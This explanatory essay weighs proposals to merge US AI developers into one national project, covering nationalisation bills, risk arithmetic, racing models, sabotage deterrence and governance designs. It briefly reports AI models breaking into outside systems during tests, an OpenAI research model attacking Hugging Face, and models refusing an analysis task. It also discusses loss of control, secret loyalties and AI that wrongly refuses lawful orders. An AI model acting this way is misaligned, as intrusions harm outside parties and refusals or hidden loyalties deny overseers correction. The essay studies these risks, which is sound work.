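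## The proposal for a single national AI project

Many scenarios for losing control of AI begin with a race in which nobody dares to slow down. Some people therefore want the United States to merge its leading AI developers into one project that the government runs or closely supervises. Such a project would have no American rivals to beat, and officials would have only one developer to watch. The project would also give its leaders more power over AI than any company has now. The nearest precedent is the Manhattan Project, but that began as a secret government programme, while today's leading developers are private companies with customers around the world.

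### From inspection to ownership

Governments can take control of a company without buying or seizing it. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* describes a series of steps. First, developers have to report large training runs, test results and incidents. Then the government gains a say over who may use dangerous capabilities. Later it ties the companies into defence work, with classified models and first claim on their chips and electricity. It would take over a company outright only if all this failed or after a crisis.

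According to the article, American developers will probably stay privately owned but become more like defence contractors. A government takeover would be more likely if officials learned of a major training run too late, if the armed forces came to depend on a model, or if China made a breakthrough. The Chinese government could take over its developers more easily, but it has other ways to steer them, and a takeover might drive away their best engineers.

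Others have proposed going straight to a single project. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a Manhattan Project for advanced AI. That year Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted that the US government would start one within a few years. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) note in *Superintelligence Strategy* that an international version, a "CERN for AI" named after the European physics laboratory, has interested fewer policymakers. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, argues that nuclear analogies are misguiding AI policy.

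The government already has a large AI programme, but it does not merge any developers. *White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Genesis Mission, led by the Energy Department, uses AI to speed up science in 278 projects.

Partial nationalisation would give the public a share in the companies. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced a bill in June 2026 to take half the stock of the largest AI companies through a one-time tax, as Cappelletti (2026) reports in *Bernie Sanders unveils plan to give the public direct ownership*. The bill covers AI companies with at least $200 million in annual revenue, according to 华尔街见闻's *美参议员桑德斯：对美国大型AI公司一次性征收50%股权税，设立主权财富基金* (2026). The government would get equal representation on the companies' boards and could block decisions that hurt the public. In *US senator thinks AI companies should be paying you thousands*, McNeal (2026)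 puts the resulting fund at about $7 trillion, enough for a first yearly payment of $1,000 to everyone in the country.

President Trump said that he and Sanders had "certain things that aren't that far apart", according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*. Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks disagreed, calling Sanders' proposal for government equity a "stupidity tax" (Ma, 2026). The R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says that every major technological revolution has produced similar calls for political control.

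Some writers want full public ownership. Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, compares AI to a weapon of mass destruction that oligarchs should not hold. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders (2026), in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them*, support nationalizing the two companies if investors reject them. OpenAI's Sam Altman said in March 2026 that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", according to Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI*. AGI (artificial general intelligence) means AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people.

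These supporters want different things, including safety, democratic control, a share of the profits and a lead over China. Senator Sanders's bill would give the government a great deal of power but leave the companies separate, so the number of developers that could lose control of their models would stay the same. A shareholder common to all the companies might discourage them from racing each other, unless it wanted bigger dividends.

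### Why fewer developers might be safer

The simplest argument for merging developers is arithmetic. If each of n developers independently has a chance p of a serious loss of control, the chance that at least one of them has one is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 5%, this is 5% for one developer, 23% for five and 40% for ten.

Careful developers can also go wrong because each decides alone, a problem that Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg named the unilateralist's curse. Suppose several developers could each release the same model, and its true value to the world is −1. Each makes an honest, independent estimate of that value, with errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and releases the model if the estimate is above zero. A single developer would wrongly release it 16% of the time. Because the most optimistic developer can release the model whatever the others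 decide, the chance of a wrong release rises to 58% with five developers and 82% with ten.

Stuart Armstrong, Bostrom and Carl Shulman added rivalry in *Racing to the Precipice*. In their model, each team has an ability c and chooses a level of care s between 0 and 1. Care slows a team down, so the team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI is safe with probability s, and otherwise everyone suffers a disaster. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 1 − e if a rival wins safely, and 0 after a disaster. Here e measures enmity, or how much teams hate losing to one another.

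Suppose the teams know one another's abilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses a level of care s, the runner-up can overtake by choosing a level just below s − Δ. It prefers this to losing if s − Δ > s(1 − e), where e is the enmity between the teams, or equivalently if s > Δ/e. The leader therefore cannot take more care than Δ/e without giving the runner-up a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and complete enmity (e = 1), the leader chooses a level of 0.2, and the chance of disaster is 80%. If enmity is 0.5, the chance falls to 60%.

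More teams usually mean a smaller lead. If the abilities of n teams fall at random between 0 and 1, the average gap between the top two is 1/(n + 1). With complete enmity, the average chance of disaster is then 67% for two teams, 83% for five and 91% for ten. A lone team has nobody to beat and takes every precaution. These percentages come from the model's assumptions and are not forecasts. Armstrong and his co-authors also found that teams took more risks when they knew more about one another's abilities, which weakens the case that openness would calm a race.

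### What the arithmetic leaves out

Developers use similar methods and learn from one another's models, so their failures may have a common cause. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta disclosed that their models had broken into outside systems during tests. The table shows the effect of a common cause if each developer's own risk stays at 5%. In the middle column, 3 percentage points of that risk come from a flaw that would affect every developer at once.

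| Developers | Independent failures | Partly shared cause | Entirely shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 13% | 5% |
| 10 | 40% | 21% | 5% |

The more the developers have in common, the less a merger would achieve.

A merged project might also be more reckless than the companies it replaced. It would have more computing power, and its leaders could keep failures secret and dismiss critics who had nowhere else to go. If five companies each have an independent 5% risk, their combined risk is about 23%, and a single project is safer only if its own risk is lower. Even 5% would be far above the three-in-a-million chance of igniting the atmosphere that the physicist Arthur Compton set as his limit before the first atomic test, according to Hendrycks and colleagues.

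The size of the failure matters too, unless any failure would kill everyone. If five companies each had a 5% risk of failure, the expected number of failures would be 0.25, compared with 0.05 for a merged project with the same 5% risk. The merger would therefore increase the expected harm if the project's failure were more than five times as bad as a company's. That could happen if the project controlled most of the country's AI chips and worked inside its armed forces. A merger would also leave fewer outsiders able to help. When American models refused to analyse the attack on Hugging Face, the company could turn to another developer's model.

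### Racing, security and power

Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) examines the proposal in more detail. A merger would end the race among Western companies, though teams inside the project might still compete. Regulation could also restrain that race. Competition has some benefits, since rivals examine one another's systems, publish safety research to look responsible, and try to win customers who want safer products.

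China would still be a competitor after the merger. Pooling chips might give the United States a larger lead, and therefore more time to pause when AI became dangerous. But China might merge its own developers in response, or try to delay the Americans by blockading Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. Bureaucracy could also slow the project and use up the time gained from the extra chips. Officials who had justified the project by the need to beat China might find it politically hard to pause, even with a comfortable lead.

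Whether merging American developers reduces the risk of losing control can depend on China's response. In a hypothetical case, five American developers and one Chinese developer each have an independent 5% risk of losing control, so the chance of at least one loss is 26%. Merging the five American developers leaves two projects and lowers that chance to 10%. If rivalry between the two projects raised each one's risk above about 14%, the merger would no longer reduce the overall risk.

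The effect on security is also uncertain. A single project would have fewer systems to guard and could use the government's best protection. But it would be a more valuable target, so spies would try harder and start sooner. If it were very large, it would also have many employees and buildings to protect. Forethought thinks a merger would do more to keep model weights from criminals and weak states than from China. The government could instead require strong security at several companies.

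The effect of a single project on power is clearer. Without competing projects, fewer people would have both the skill and the motive to expose wrongdoing. The project would have less reason to sell its best models, so everyone else would have weaker ones. It would also work so closely with the government that neither could easily restrain the other. Rules could require the project to submit to outside checks and to share its models, as companies do because they need customers, but it could abandon those rules once it was strong enough.

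Forethought concludes that centralisation is "probably net bad" because of this concentration of power, but stresses that it could easily be wrong. Its researchers put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, so someone who thinks the risk is much higher could accept the rest of their analysis and still want a merger. They also doubt that a single project is inevitable. For example, if revenue from AGI is more than twice the cost of developing it, two developers can share the market and still cover their costs.

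### Whether one ruler would be safest

Forethought treats concentrated power as a drawback of the merger, but *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, a 2026 blog post about artificial superintelligence (ASI), argues that it might be the least dangerous option. If many people had AI that could invent weapons and improve itself, one of them would eventually use it to attack. Defenders would have to be ready for every new weapon, and stopping people from building them would require such thorough surveillance that whoever ran it would hold supreme power anyway. With more parties involved, somebody would also be more likely to create a misaligned AI.

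The post then argues that absolute power might improve a ruler. Past rulers feared being killed, received flattering advice and lived off their subjects' labour. A ruler with an obedient superintelligence would have no rivals to fear, could get honest advice and could make everyone rich at almost no cost. The post predicts a good outcome 90–99% of the time, on the grounds that most people feel more sympathy than cruelty. It argues that rule by a small group would be better than rule by one person, and that slowing AI down would be better than either.

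One reader compared this to saying that "the real dictatorship has never been tried". He argued that powerful people who hurt others for a small profit were evil whatever their incentives. The reply was that a ruler who could have anything would no longer need to exploit anyone. That may be true, but it doesn't address the period before the ruler's power is secure. The post accepts that competition for power rewards bad people and makes them worse, and leaders would have to win such a competition to run the project. Nobody has ever held power as secure as the post imagines, so its percentages are guesses. If they are wrong, people might have no way to remove the ruler.

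*All Watched Over*, a July 2026 essay by an AI safety researcher, argues that nobody, including an AI, should have a monopoly on intelligence. It attributes the United States' survival for 250 years to checks and balances rather than to the virtue of its presidents. Governments have used real threats, such as Soviet spies and terrorists, to justify taking away too much freedom. The essay does not explain how a free society would stop someone whose AI had designed a devastating weapon. It supports safeguards but argues that trying to eliminate every risk would fail and take away people's liberty.

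### Spreading out the defences

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give a fuller account of how society could defend itself. They expect AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did, and to remain under human control. They oppose nonproliferation policies, which limit how many actors can get powerful AI. A national project would need such policies to remain the only one, because outsiders could otherwise soon build their own models.

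Narayanan and Kapoor think that relying on restricted access creates single points of failure. If someone steals and leaks the weights, or finds a cheaper way to train a model, the restriction fails, and society may have neglected its other defences. When many products depend on the same model, attackers can use one flaw against all of them, as computer worms did with Microsoft Windows. Restrictions also keep most safety researchers away from the best models.

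Their alternative is resilience, the ability to limit the damage when something goes wrong. Against biological attacks, for example, companies that make DNA can screen their orders and governments can track dangerous materials. These defences work whether the attacker used AI, a textbook or the internet. Early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and better security for hospitals would also be useful however AI turns out.

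They concede that other measures they support, such as releasing open models and having several competing regulators, might make a superintelligence harder to control, and recommend pursuing these measures cautiously and being ready to change course. Society may not get the chance to change course if its first serious failure is irreversible. They also expect organisations to test AI in unimportant jobs before trusting it with important ones. But OpenAI's research model was still in testing when it attacked Hugging Face, so an AI can cause harm before anyone has decided to trust it with any job.

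The journalist Derek Thompson accepted Kapoor and Narayanan's view that AI will affect jobs slowly, but thought its dangers justified extraordinary restrictions. They answered him in a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They agreed that slow adoption doesn't protect against misuse, since an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. But they argued that the danger depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from it. For years, free programs have been able to find software flaws far faster than people can, and defenders benefited because they could examine their own systems more closely.

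They call a government measure extraordinary if it acts before anyone has demonstrated harm, burdens people other than the wrongdoers, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. A measure that does all three needs an especially strong justification. In the 1990s the US government restricted exports of encryption software and wanted a way to read private messages. It later dropped most of these restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking.

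Nuclear controls could work because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to make. Kapoor and Narayanan see no equivalent bottleneck for AI and think restrictions can provide only a few months' delay. Their view understates the importance of advanced chips, which export controls can block. But these controls limit who can train the next model much more than who can run an existing one. A few months could be valuable if hospitals and power companies used them to repair their systems. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that restrictions may help for a short time, and admit that the US government has been bad at the patient work that resilience requires.

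### Deterring a monopoly by sabotage

Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt, and current Meta AI chief Alexandr Wang take superintelligence seriously and support nonproliferation, but they think a national project would provoke an attack. China would be in danger if the United States lost control of its AI, and at the mercy of the United States if it kept control. China would therefore have reason to stop the project in either case, and the United States would have the same reason to stop a Chinese one.

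Hendrycks and colleagues call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. A state could spy on a rival's project, then secretly corrupt its training data or make its chips fail. If that did not work, it could openly attack the data centre's cooling or power supply, and finally bomb it. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building an ordinary one and would not keep out hackers or disloyal employees. A merged project might be especially exposed, with its chips in one desert compound easily visible to satellites and a staff that included many Chinese nationals.

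The standoff would require states to make clear what would provoke an attack, put data centres far from cities and let rivals see that ordinary commercial AI was harmless. Hendrycks and his co-authors hope this would give states time to agree on inspections and joint off-switches.

The comparison with nuclear deterrence is imperfect because a state can see a nuclear attack and retaliate afterwards, but it would have to sabotage an AI project before the project succeeded, so it would have to judge correctly how close the project was to success. Training runs often fail for ordinary reasons, which Hendrycks and colleagues see as useful cover for secret attacks, but an attack that the victim mistakes for a bug does not deter anyone. Copies of the weights stored elsewhere might also survive an attack. An open attack on a data centre could start a war between nuclear powers.

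Sabotage also reverses the unilateralist's curse. If any of several states can stop a project, the most fearful state decides for everyone and may destroy one that was safe. The arrangement could keep the United States and China from dominating each other, but countries that cannot sabotage projects would have no veto.

### Designs that try to reduce both dangers

Developers can avoid the unilateralist's curse without merging if they decide together. In the earlier example, there was a 58% chance that at least one of five developers acting alone would release a harmful model. If at least three of the five had to approve the release, the chance would fall to about 3%, well below the 16% for one developer deciding alone. The voting body would need members who judged independently, since five officials who all feared the same president would not provide five separate opinions. It would also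 need the power to stop a developer that ignored the vote.

Several projects could instead operate under common rules. Forethought suggests that developers might need a central body's permission to train significantly more capable models. The body would have to know where large concentrations of chips were, employ people who could judge the danger, and get China to accept similar limits. It might also have to keep what it learned confidential, because in Armstrong's model teams race harder when they know one another's strength. Hendrycks and his co-authors suggest that AI inspectors could one day examine a project and report only whether it had obeyed the rules.

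A central project could instead be limited to training the basic models, testing their safety, and sharing models nearly as good as its best with several companies, which would adapt and sell them. This would preserve some competition and leave outsiders with powerful AI. Someone outside the project would need to verify that it was not secretly keeping much better models, and have the power to make it comply if it was. Each company would also need strong security, since a thief could steal the model weights from any of them.

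Developers could also limit whom the AI obeys. Making it loyal to the law could help prevent AI-enabled coups, whether there was one project or several. This would require training methods that reliably control an AI's aims, and independent experts with enough access to find secret loyalties. Narayanan and Kapoor object to letting AI systems make safety decisions for themselves, because this gives them more autonomy. Somebody would therefore need legal authority, assigned before a crisis began, to correct an AI that wrongly refused a lawful order.
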